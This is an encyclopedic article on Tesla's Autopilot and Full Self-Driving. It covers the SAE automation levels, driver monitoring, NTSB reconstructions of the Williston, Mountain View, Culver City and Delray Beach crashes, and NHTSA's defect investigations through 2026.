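# Tesla's Autopilot: its crashes, how the company handled them, and public trust in driver assistance

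## What Autopilot is, and who investigates its crashes

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that Tesla, the American electric-car maker, released in October 2015. Its two functions are Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable package that Tesla has sold since 2016, also changes lanes, turns at junctions and stops for traffic lights on city streets. Neither package replaces the driver, who must always watch the road and step in when the system makes a mistake. People have died in crashes with these systems switched on, and the deaths have led to federal investigations, lawsuits and a long debate about how far people should trust driver assistance.

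### Who is driving

The usual scale for such systems has six levels and comes from *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard of the engineers' association SAE International.

| Level | SAE's name | Part of the person in the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drives; the car gives warnings or momentary help at most |
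| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drives, with continuous help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Drives and supervises, with continuous help in both |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does not drive while the system is on, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does not drive, within a limited area or set of conditions |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does not drive anywhere |

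Autopilot and FSD (Supervised) are both Level 2 systems. The US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sums up the human's role at that level as "You drive, you monitor." A chart from SAE (2022) describes the person as driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". From Level 3 upwards, the person in the driver's seat is not driving while the feature is on, according to the Queensland Government's *Journey to driverless cars*.

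The levels rank responsibility, which is not quite the same as ability. FSD can cross a city without the driver touching the controls, while a Level 3 system might work only in slow motorway traffic. But the Level 3 system must alert the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. A Level 2 driver has no such guarantee, because the software can make an error without detecting it, and only someone who is already watching can correct it. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model Y owner's manual, warns that the car may in rare cases fail to slow or stop properly for a stop sign or traffic light, and that drivers should never predict where it will stop. It adds, "You are driving Model Y at all times."

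A system's operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions it was designed for. In the same chapter, Tesla describes cruise control and Autosteer as features for multi-lane roads with clear lane markings, and FSD as usable on any type of road. Rain, dirty cameras and faded markings can degrade all of them. Drivers can ignore the manual and use a system outside its design domain unless the software prevents it. Accident reports on Autopilot repeatedly mention the lack of such a software lock.

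### From Autopilot to Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla began selling FSD in October 2016 as a $3,000 addition to a $5,000 package, Enhanced Autopilot. At the time, no customer's car could navigate city streets. Tesla released that feature to a small group of testers in October 2020 as a "beta", meaning unfinished software that users try out. By September 2022 about 160,000 people in the United States and Canada had it, and that November Tesla opened it to every North American customer who had paid for the option. In 2024, with version 12 of the software, the company replaced "Beta" in the name with "(Supervised)", as InsideEVs reported.

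Tesla included Autopilot on every vehicle for nearly seven years, according to the electric-car news site Electrek (2026). It stopped doing so on 22 January 2026 for new cars in the United States and Canada. Buyers there now get only cruise control and pay $99 a month for automatic steering, CBT News reported. Tesla had also come under legal pressure in California over the product's name.

Tesla's own pages confirm the change for North America, but not for every other market. Tesla's US product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists cruise control and the active safety features as the base to which FSD adds. *About Self-Driving*, another chapter of Tesla's manual, now puts the whole suite under the heading "Self-Driving" and has moved Autosteer to a list of features whose availability depends on market and date of manufacture. In June 2026, however, a European Tesla page, *Autopilot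 and Full Self-Driving Capability*, still described Autopilot as standard on every new car. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla also renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany's transport ministry called the old name misleading.

Tesla's driverless taxis are a separate service, Robotaxi. In October 2026 it ran in six US metropolitan areas, mostly within small zones and on low-speed routes, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*. When no one supervises the car, the service fits Level 4, which means driving without a human driver but only inside a limited area. Tesla now says unsupervised driving will come to customers' own cars in the second quarter of 2027, but Lambert notes that it will be only for owners who add their cars to the Robotaxi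 fleet. Until then, every privately owned Tesla needs an attentive driver.

### How the car checks on its driver

Tesla first monitored drivers by measuring torque, the twisting force of their hands on the steering wheel. If the sensor registered no force for a while, the car showed an alert. Electrek has reported that this was the only check for years. Torque is a poor measure of attention because a driver can tug at the wheel while reading a phone, and someone watching the road closely with a light grip may still set off the alert.

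In 2021 Tesla also began using the cabin camera to check whether the driver was looking at the road or holding a phone. Software update 2024.9.5 then made the camera the main monitor. Notebookcheck reported that steering-wheel torque remained the fallback for cars without a cabin camera and for cases where the camera could not see enough, such as when the driver wore sunglasses and a low-brimmed hat. According to the current Model Y manual, sunglasses alone no longer prevent the camera from monitoring the driver, and the car prompts the driver to turn the wheel slightly only when their hands and arms are out of the camera's view. Tesla still requires drivers of the 2012 to 2020 Model S to keep their hands on the wheel, including when they use *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, according to that car's manual.

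A driver who keeps looking away gets increasingly strong warnings. If these fail, the system switches itself off for the rest of the drive. If the driver still does not take the wheel, the car sounds a continuous chime, turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. Tesla counts each shutdown as a "strikeout", and five of them suspend Autosteer and FSD for a week. But Tesla forgives a strikeout after three and a half days without another, so a driver who caused a shutdown every fourth day would never face a suspension.

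How well the monitoring works in practice is disputed. In September 2026, a US congressman asked NHTSA about it after footage showed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). These cases mean that the checks can fail when a driver falls asleep, which is the situation they exist for. They don't establish how often this happens, since nobody knows how many drivers stayed awake or slept unfilmed.

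### Who investigates, and who can act

In the United States, two federal agencies divide the work of investigating Autopilot crashes. One, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), picks a small number of road crashes, reconstructs each in detail and publishes a finding on the probable cause, along with recommendations to carmakers, regulators and others. It cannot enforce these recommendations.

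NHTSA has the enforcement powers. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, so the agency does not approve cars before they go on sale. It gets involved afterwards, usually once complaints or crashes have begun to form a pattern. It can then open a defect investigation, demand records from the maker and press for a recall, which it can order if the maker refuses. Much of the evidence is telemetry, data that a car records and sends to its maker, such as speed, steering, braking and whether assistance was on. Tesla therefore often has the best account of a crash before any investigator does.

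Since 2021 NHTSA has also required manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving, under its Standing General Order. These reports depend on whether the system was "engaged", meaning switched on at the moment of the crash or within a stated period before it. Without that period, a driver who braked one second before impact would count as having driven unassisted, because pressing the brake, taking over the steering or an automatic emergency stop switches FSD off. A system can be engaged without having caused the crash, as when another car hits a Tesla on Autopilot from behind at a red light.

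In US law, a recall means that the maker must remedy a safety defect at no cost to the owner, and a software update can be the remedy. Tesla sends its updates over the air, so a recalled car may be fixed while parked overnight, without a trip to the workshop. The December 2023 recall of about two million cars worked this way. Such updates reach a whole fleet quickly, but they also mean that "Autopilot" in a 2016 accident report and "Autopilot" in a 2023 recall notice are different software, so a finding about one does not automatically apply to the other.

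States also have some power over carmakers. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that build and sell cars there, and it used that power to police Tesla's advertising. According to the news story *Tesla discontinues Autopilot in bid to boost adoption*, a judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot and FSD deceptively. The company faced a 30-day suspension of its manufacturing and dealer licences, and the DMV then gave it 60 days to comply. The DMV also oversees driverless cars in the state. Lambert says Tesla has safety drivers in its Bay Area taxis because it is reluctant to hand over the data that California requires for any system beyond Level 2.

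Unlike NHTSA, European authorities test and approve a car or component before it can go on the road. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) for the Netherlands alone and stressed that a car with it "is not self-driving". Electrek (2026) reported that the approval rests partly on a United Nations regulation for driver-assistance systems and partly on exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's approval rules. According to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, Article 39 lets a member state approve technology for which no common rules exist yet.

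In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed questions in parliament in June 2026, the Dutch authority RDW reported more than 3,000 hours of its own testing on tracks and public roads. It also compared data from test cars running FSD in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it. Drivers of test cars may well supervise more carefully than owners do after a year of uneventful trips, so the comparison cannot establish how safe the system is when owners use it. RDW added that nearly 40,000 cars had since covered about 24 million kilometres without "any relevant incidents". That is reassuring about common failures, but the distance is too short to show much about the risk of deaths, which occur at a rate of a few per billion kilometres on Dutch roads. RDW's wording seems to have become more careful. It called the system safer than other driver assistance when it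 announced the approval, but "at least as safe" in June.

RDW now requires safety reports from Tesla every month instead of every year, and can impose measures on the company if the reports raise concerns. Outsiders can check less than RDW can, since RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it may publish, and Popa reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. The Dutch result also can't be applied to American Teslas, because RDW says the European and American versions of the software are not comparable.

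Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Dutch lead. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The deciding committee may vote on 15 December 2026, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group.

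### Trust, overreliance and calibrated trust

Trust in a machine is a willingness to depend on it without checking everything it does. Overreliance means depending on a system more than its abilities justify. Calibrated trust matches what the system can do, so it will usually be high in some situations and low in others.

A satnav's directions, for example, are nearly always right on main roads, so a driver who ignores them there and gets lost has trusted it too little. A driver who keeps going down a farm track because the map wrongly shows it as a through road has trusted it too much. Someone with calibrated trust follows the directions on the main road but looks carefully at the track. Persuading everyone to trust their satnav more would help the driver who got lost but endanger the one on the farm track.

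Another difficulty with Level 2 driving is that good performance can weaken the supervision it depends on. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system makes a dangerous error every 50 miles, and its nervous driver misses one error in 1,000. An error then goes uncorrected about once in 50,000 miles. Now suppose a better version makes an error only every 5,000 miles, but its driver, after months of uneventful driving, misses one in five. An error then goes uncorrected once in 25,000 miles, twice as often as before, even though the software makes a hundredth as many errors. Observation and experiment are needed to establish whether real drivers become that inattentive, and the answer may differ between monitoring systems.

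News of a fatal crash may affect the public and Tesla owners differently. Most people have never used Autopilot or FSD and know them from the news, so a widely reported death may put them off a system that would have helped them. Owners can weigh the same report against thousands of miles of their own experience. If those miles went smoothly, they may conclude that the driver who died did something wrong, and keep looking at their phones while driving.

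## What accident investigators found in individual crashes

The NTSB investigated four crashes between 2016 and 2019 in which a Tesla had Autopilot on, two in Florida and two in California. In all four, it found that the driver was inattentive and that Tesla's design had helped to cause the crash.

### Williston, May 2016

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 40-year-old man was travelling east in a Tesla Model S on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway near Williston, Florida. An oncoming truck turned left across his lanes towards a side road. The Tesla hit the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, which sheared off the roof and killed him. The weather was clear and the sun was high behind the car.

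The driver's trip had lasted 41 minutes, with Autopilot on for 37 of them, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). In that time the steering-wheel sensor detected his hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The car displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and six of those times it also chimed. It never reached the second, louder chime, so he apparently touched the wheel each time, which reset the warning sequence. The longest stretch between alerts without detected hands was nearly six minutes.

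At 4:34:21 p.m. the Tesla's driver made his last input, raising the cruise speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. The car hit the trailer one minute and 51 seconds later, and its log shows no braking or change of steering in between. The two drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, the time the Tesla took to travel the 1,132 feet from a slight crest in the road to the crash. A witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before the truck began to turn, so the truck did not block the road for all of that time. Still, the NTSB concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

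Autopilot did not slow the car because the software never identified the truck. Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were switched on, but Tesla had designed them for vehicles ahead in the same lane. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none reported emergency braking designed for crossing traffic either, in cars up to model year 2016.

In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads", meaning roads that traffic joins and leaves by ramps. US-27A has junctions and private driveways. Earlier in the trip, the driver had also used Autopilot on State Road 24, a two-lane road with no central divider. The software could distinguish the two roads, since it held the car to 5 mph over the limit on State Road 24 and would have allowed 90 mph on US-27A, but it let the driver turn on Autopilot on both. Christopher Hart, an NTSB board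 member, added that the manual was ambiguous, since US-27A "is arguably a highway".

Investigators never learned why the driver wasn't watching the road. His phone records showed no call or text near the time of the crash, and examinations of the phone and one of his laptops were inconclusive because both were damaged. The NTSB inferred "overreliance" from his choice of roads and the long stretches with his hands off the wheel. That inference is reasonable, but the log would look the same if he had watched the road for half an hour with his hands in his lap and then looked away for ten seconds.

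The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by permitting the car driver's "prolonged disengagement from the driving task" and by letting him use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against. The truck driver had cannabis in his blood, but investigators could not determine whether it had impaired him.

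### Mountain View, March 2018

On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old Apple employee was commuting in a Tesla Model X on US-101 in Mountain View, California. At the junction with State Route 85, an exit lane splits off to the left. A paved triangle edged with white lines, called a "gore", separates the exit lane from the main lanes and ends at a concrete barrier. The Tesla steered into the gore, sped up and hit the barrier. The driver died of his injuries.

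The times below combine the NTSB's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018) with the agency's later findings, as reported by ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine.

| Time before impact | Recorded data |
|---|---|
| 18 min 55 s | Autopilot comes on for the last time |
| More than 15 min | The last of three alerts to hold the wheel |
| 10 to 6 s | The car follows another at 64 to 66 mph, with cruise control set to 75 mph |
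| 6 s | The sensor registers no hands from here on |
| 5.9 s (560 feet) | Autosteer starts to steer left, towards the gore |
| 3.9 s (375 feet) | Cruise control no longer detects a car ahead and accelerates from 61.9 mph |
| 0 s | The car hits the barrier at 70.8 mph, with no collision warning and no braking by car or driver |

The preliminary report put the start of the steering at seven seconds, so the exact sequence is uncertain by about a second.

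Worn paint probably explains why the car steered into the gore. A slide presentation for the NTSB (Poland, 2022) listed the sensors' inability to recognise poor lane markings on the right side of the gore. If the software missed that line, it could have treated the gore as a lane and centred the car in it. With no vehicle ahead in this supposed lane, cruise control then sped up as it would on an open road. This is a reconstruction, though, and the probable cause refers only to "system limitations".

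Fortune (2020) reported that the same car had veered towards the same barrier before, yet the driver still let the system steer at that spot. He had presumably seen this failure and corrected it, so his case suggests that drivers can rely too much on a system even when they know its limits.

A game was active in the foreground on the driver's phone during the trip. The NTSB concluded that it had "likely" distracted him, because no hands were detected on the steering wheel and he did not react before the crash. Phone data can't establish where he was looking in the last six seconds.

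Shorter limits on hands-off driving would probably not have saved the driver. In the final minute before the crash, the sensor detected his hands on the wheel three times, for 34 seconds in total, and the last stretch without them lasted only six seconds. Even the United Nations rule that the NTSB had cited in its Williston report, which requires a first warning after 15 seconds, would not have produced an alert in that stretch, though a camera that tracked his eyes might have.

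The barrier's crash attenuator, a cushion that crumples to absorb an impact, was not working because a Toyota Prius had crushed it on 12 March. The California Highway Patrol failed to report the damage, and the state's transport department, Caltrans, was slow to repair such equipment. A Caltrans worker photographed the collapsed cushion three days before the Tesla hit it, according to the NTSB (2019).

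The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering the car into the gore (the area between diverging lanes) and the driver failing to respond because he was distracted and relied too heavily on Autopilot. The car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash, and the unrepaired crash attenuator made his injuries more severe.

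### Culver City and Delray Beach

Two months before the Mountain View crash, a Model S hit a parked fire truck on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. Nobody was hurt, so investigators could interview the driver and compare his account with the data. He had owned the car for about six months and had not read the manual, but he knew that it did not fully drive itself and said the name "Autopilot" was therefore inaccurate. He had been eating a bagel and drinking coffee. A witness thought he was looking down at a phone or other device, but he told police that the radio had distracted him.

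The Tesla was following another vehicle at about 21 mph. Three to four seconds before the crash, that vehicle changed lanes to get around the fire truck. Autopilot then detected nothing ahead and accelerated towards its set speed, which the driver remembered as 65 mph and the log recorded as 80. The collision warning came 0.49 seconds before impact, too late to help, and the car hit the truck at 31 mph. Tesla's manual warned that this could happen when a vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals a stationary one.

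Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip, according to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). The sensor detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time, and not at all in the last three minutes and 41 seconds. Tesla had shortened the warning intervals after the Williston crash, but the software still allowed ten minutes without hands on the wheel in slow traffic. The NTSB included Autopilot's design in the probable cause, along with the driver's inattention and his disregard of Tesla's guidance.

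The crash at Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 was almost a repeat of Williston. A truck slowed at a stop sign but didn't stop, and pulled out across US Highway 441 at about 11 mph. A Model 3 hit the trailer at 69 mph and passed underneath. The impact sheared off the roof and killed the 50-year-old driver, who had not braked or steered away. Crossing trucks were still a danger even though the car, a 2018 model, had newer hardware than the one at Williston, as Tesla had introduced a new generation of sensors and computers in October 2016.

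### The chain of causes

When the NTSB investigated the Mountain View crash, it also reviewed the other three for common problems. In each of the four, the system missed a hazard or detected it too late. The driver had also stopped watching the road, and an attention check based on the steering wheel did not prevent this.

Using Autopilot on roads it wasn't intended for was a factor only in the two Florida crashes, at Williston and Delray Beach. If Autopilot had been limited to freeways, the kind of road Tesla built it for, it would probably have been off in both. That limit would not have changed the two California crashes, which happened on freeways, US-101 and Interstate 405. Better driver monitoring could have helped in all four crashes.

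The NTSB names causes and contributing factors, which differed from crash to crash. It does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

| Crash | Tesla driver | Other people and agencies | Tesla | NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Inattention due to overreliance | Truck driver failed to yield | Design permitted disengagement and misuse (contributing) | Not named |
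| Culver City, 2018 | Inattention, overreliance, use against guidance | None named | Design permitted disengagement | Not named |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Distraction, overreliance | Highway Patrol and Caltrans (severity of injuries) | Autopilot steered into the gore; weak monitoring (contributing) | Not named |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Inattention due to overreliance | Truck driver failed to yield | Design permitted disengagement; no limit on where it worked (both contributing) | No method to verify such limits (contributing) |

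Williston and Delray Beach make the best comparison because the collisions were so alike. In its Delray Beach report, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the NTSB newly blamed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions and cited NHTSA for not having developed a way to check such restrictions. It probably added these findings because it had asked Tesla and NHTSA for these measures in 2017, a year and a half before the second man died.

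The evidence is stronger for what the car did than for what the driver was doing or why. Speeds, steering, braking and alerts come from telemetry, which proved more reliable than the Culver City driver's memory of his own cruise setting. But at Williston only Tesla had the software to read the log, so investigators depended on the company to retrieve and interpret it. The record of hands on the wheel is indirect, because the sensor measures torque and can miss a light touch, which the Culver City driver said he had kept throughout. Investigators inferred inattention from the lack of any reaction, and that inference is strong when a driver does nothing before hitting something in plain view. It is harder to prove that overreliance caused the inattention, since people also look at their phones in cars with no automation.

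### What became of the recommendations

In September 2017 the NTSB made two recommendations to Tesla and five other manufacturers of Level 2 cars. It asked them to add safeguards that limit each system to the conditions it was designed for (H-17-41), and to develop better ways to sense whether the driver is engaged and to alert a driver who isn't (H-17-42).

The other manufacturers replied. Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW, for instance, explained how their systems kept drivers engaged, and the NTSB found their answers acceptable, according to Claims Journal (2020). Tesla had no formal correspondence with the officials who track recommendations. An NTSB spokesman said this was "not the norm", as most recipients answer within 90 days. In February 2020 the NTSB changed Tesla's status on both recommendations to "Open—Unacceptable Response".

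Tesla had still not officially replied to the NTSB's two requests when the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to the company in October 2021, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*. Tesla was by then testing more advanced software on public roads, and PBS reported that Homendy criticized the company for not first fixing "the very design shortcomings" behind three fatal crashes. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists both requests. The only closing date beside them, September 2024, appears after H-17-43, a related request to trade associations.

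Despite its silence on the recommendations, Tesla later switched to camera monitoring, the kind of change H-17-42 called for, whether or not the recommendation prompted it. Tesla now describes FSD as usable on any type of road, so a limit by road type under H-17-41 would exclude little. The company has widened the stated domain instead of restricting the software to a narrow one.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to evaluate Autopilot for safety defects and to find a way to verify that manufacturers limit their systems to suitable conditions. NHTSA (2020) declined both requests. It had not determined that a defect investigation was warranted "at this time", and it called the verification method "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical". It argued that the conditions include weather, light, traffic and speed as well as road type, and that systems differ widely and change with every update.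 A system locked to mapped roads would also be hard to examine on a test track.

The agencies' underlying disagreement was about the driver. In its letter, NHTSA repeatedly points out that a Level 2 system relies on a fully attentive human to manage the conditions. The NTSB holds that people monitor automation poorly, as decades of research in several industries have found, so a design that relies on constant attention will sometimes fail. The four crashes support the NTSB on this point. NHTSA was right that no single test could cover every condition, but road type is one of the easier ones to cover, and the Williston car already sorted roads by type to set its speed limits. By October 2021, NHTSA was investigating Autopilot after all.

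### Two Teslas that stopped on freeways

Hart had raised another danger in 2017. If a driver ignored every warning, the Williston car's software would bring it to a full stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. Hart called this kind of design "very troubling", because a stopped car on a fast road, with no signs to warn the traffic behind, creates a risk of a serious collision.

Two fatal crashes in October 2025 resemble that scenario. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes a Model 3 that stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October. Another vehicle hit it. At 3 a.m. on 31 October, a Ford pickup struck a Tesla that had stopped in the middle of a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. These crashes differ from the NTSB's four cases, in which the Tesla failed to stop for an obstacle.

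The evidence is also much thinner. Electrek linked the crashes to driver assistance by matching their details to redacted reports from Tesla, which indicate that a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. The reports are equally consistent with the system braking for something that wasn't there, the system stopping because the driver did not respond, the driver braking, or the car losing power. Only telemetry could distinguish between these explanations, and no investigator has published any for either crash.

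Such data can greatly change how a crash is understood. FSD was also engaged in a June 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, but the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026).

### Mechanism and frequency

A good case report can establish how a crash happened, and a single one is enough to prove that a failure is possible. The Williston and Delray Beach crashes leave little doubt that Autopilot could drive at full speed into the side of a truck, and that a driver could go for minutes without touching the wheel and get no warning stronger than a chime. The two crashes were nearly identical and happened nearly three years apart, which suggests that nobody had fixed the problem.

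Case reports can't establish how often this happens. The NTSB chose these crashes because Autopilot was on, and it does not write reports about trips on which the system braked in time or an alert driver took over. It is also impossible to tell from the reports how the same drivers would have fared without Autopilot. On the ten miles of US-27A around the Williston junction, there had been 84 crashes in five years, four of them fatal. Nearly all of them must have happened in ordinary driving, because Autopilot had been available for only seven months.

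Comparing driving with and without driver assistance requires knowing how many miles people drive with the system on. The NTSB did not have that figure in 2017, and recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report it along with crashes.

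## What the US regulator found across hundreds of crashes

NHTSA looked for a defect that could explain many crashes, while the NTSB reconstructed individual ones. NHTSA's first Autopilot inquiry ended in January 2017 without finding a defect. Its second ended in April 2024, after NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and Tesla had recalled two million cars. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a permissive system with weak checks on the driver.

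### The steps of a defect investigation

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which staff gather complaints and crash reports and send the carmaker questions. If they still suspect a defect, they move to an engineering analysis, which can include vehicle tests and comparisons with other makers' cars. NHTSA must complete this analysis before it can pursue a recall, according to *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026). A carmaker can file a recall itself at any point, and Tesla has done so after talks with the agency. If NHTSA later doubts that the remedy is adequate, it can open a recall query.

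Members of the public can also petition for an investigation. In September 2026 NHTSA received a petition claiming that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petitioner supplied three video links, and NHTSA's file lists no crashes. The agency has 120 days to grant or deny a petition, so its deadline for this one is about 21 January 2027 (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

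| Inquiry | Subject | Opened | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE16-007 | Autopilot and emergency braking after the Williston crash | June 2016 | Closed January 2017, no defect found |
| PE21-020, then EA22-002 | Autopilot crashes and driver attention | August 2021 | Closed April 2024, after a recall |
| PE22-002 | Sudden braking for no visible reason | February 2022 | Closed, low hazard |
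| RQ24-009 | Whether the Autopilot recall worked | April 2024 | Apparently still open |
| PE24-031, then EA26-002 | FSD in poor visibility | October 2024 | Engineering analysis, apparently still open |
| Remote driving | Moving a car without anyone in the driver's seat | January 2025 | Closed April 2026 |
| PE25-012 | FSD breaking traffic laws | October 2025 | Preliminary evaluation, apparently still open |

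NHTSA can close an inquiry without concluding that the product is free of defects. When it ended the one on sudden braking, it cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" but added that it had not ruled out a defect. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed the remote-driving inquiry because incidents were rare and minor, and Tesla had by then improved the software's detection of obstacles and blocked cameras.

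### The inquiry that found no defect

NHTSA opened its first inquiry on 28 June 2016, seven weeks after the Williston crash. It confirmed from the car's data that neither the emergency braking nor the driver had reacted to the truck. It still found no defect, because Autopilot and the emergency braking had both worked as Tesla designed them, and no carmaker it surveyed had built emergency braking for crossing traffic. Outside analysts later disputed the closing report's claim that crashes fell 40% after Tesla introduced Autosteer.

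NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, and in 2017 it took this as a sign that the driver had failed to supervise the car. By 2024, with many more crashes to compare, it saw the same kind of evidence as a sign that Autopilot failed to keep drivers supervising.

### From parked fire trucks to 956 crashes

The second inquiry began in August 2021 with 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had driven into emergency scenes. The earliest was the Culver City collision with a fire truck. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares or cones. A driver watching the road would find such scenes hard to miss, so the crashes raised doubts about the drivers' attention as well as the software.

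By June 2022, when NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, it had widened its inquiry to driver attention in general. Fortune (2022) reported that the agency had looked at 191 crashes and removed 85 because other drivers were involved or it had too little information. The use of Autopilot on roads or in weather where its abilities were limited appeared to be the main factor in about a quarter of the remaining 106.

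The count eventually reached 956, in two batches of unequal quality. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators examined video, data logs and the cars' event-data recorders, which store the last seconds before an impact. The other 510, from the following year, came through the Standing General Order. For these they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for only a portion. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the breakdown:

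| How NHTSA classified the crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| FSD Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
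| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. It began with 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use and set aside more than half of them, which reduced the number of fatal crashes from 29 to 13. News coverage sometimes treated the allegations as established. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, for example, describes roughly 1,000 crashes in which the feature was engaged. NHTSA also set aside the FSD Beta crashes, so its findings concern Autopilot and can't simply be extended to the more capable package.

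### What drivers did before the impact

The 211 frontal crashes were the deadliest group. For 109 of them, investigators had enough data to measure how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

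In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car at 70 mph covers more than 500 feet in that time, enough to brake hard or change lanes in most conditions. But in 135 incidents for which NHTSA could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

Two of the crashes happened months before the recall. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer in a fatal crash much like those at Williston and Delray Beach. In March 2023, another Model Y, travelling at highway speed in North Carolina, struck a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have avoided the Virginia crash, and could have avoided the North Carolina crash or at least made it less severe.

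NHTSA found that many of these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria". That counts against the explanation that a few people defeated the safeguards, since a driver could obey the steering-wheel alerts and still fail to notice a truck. The pattern also held across all of Tesla's hardware versions, so newer sensors had not removed it.

Like the NTSB's case reports, though, these figures cover only crashes, and NHTSA had no comparable set of crashes from the same cars with Autopilot off. The 59 crashes are good evidence of a recurring pattern of failed supervision, but they can't show how often supervision fails or whether Autopilot made it fail more often.

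The accidental cancellations are easier to trace to the design. Turning the wheel hard enough switched Autosteer off but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In the detailed batch, 43 of 55 such cars crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. Tesla's system resisted the driver's hands and then shut off, whereas the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested pause their steering when the driver turns the wheel and then resume by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering at all.

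### How NHTSA worded the blame

NHTSA's broadest criticism of Tesla came from comparing Autopilot with other Level 2 systems on how much they control, where they work, how easily they switch on and how they check the driver. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak driver checks with permissive operation. NHTSA considered the name part of the problem, because other makers use words such as "assist" or "team" that imply a shared task. The comparison judged design and did not rank the companies by crash rate.

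In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA said that "foreseeable driver misuse" played an "apparent role" in at least 13 fatal crashes, which is weaker than finding that Autopilot caused them. It drew a stronger conclusion about the crashes as a group, writing that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

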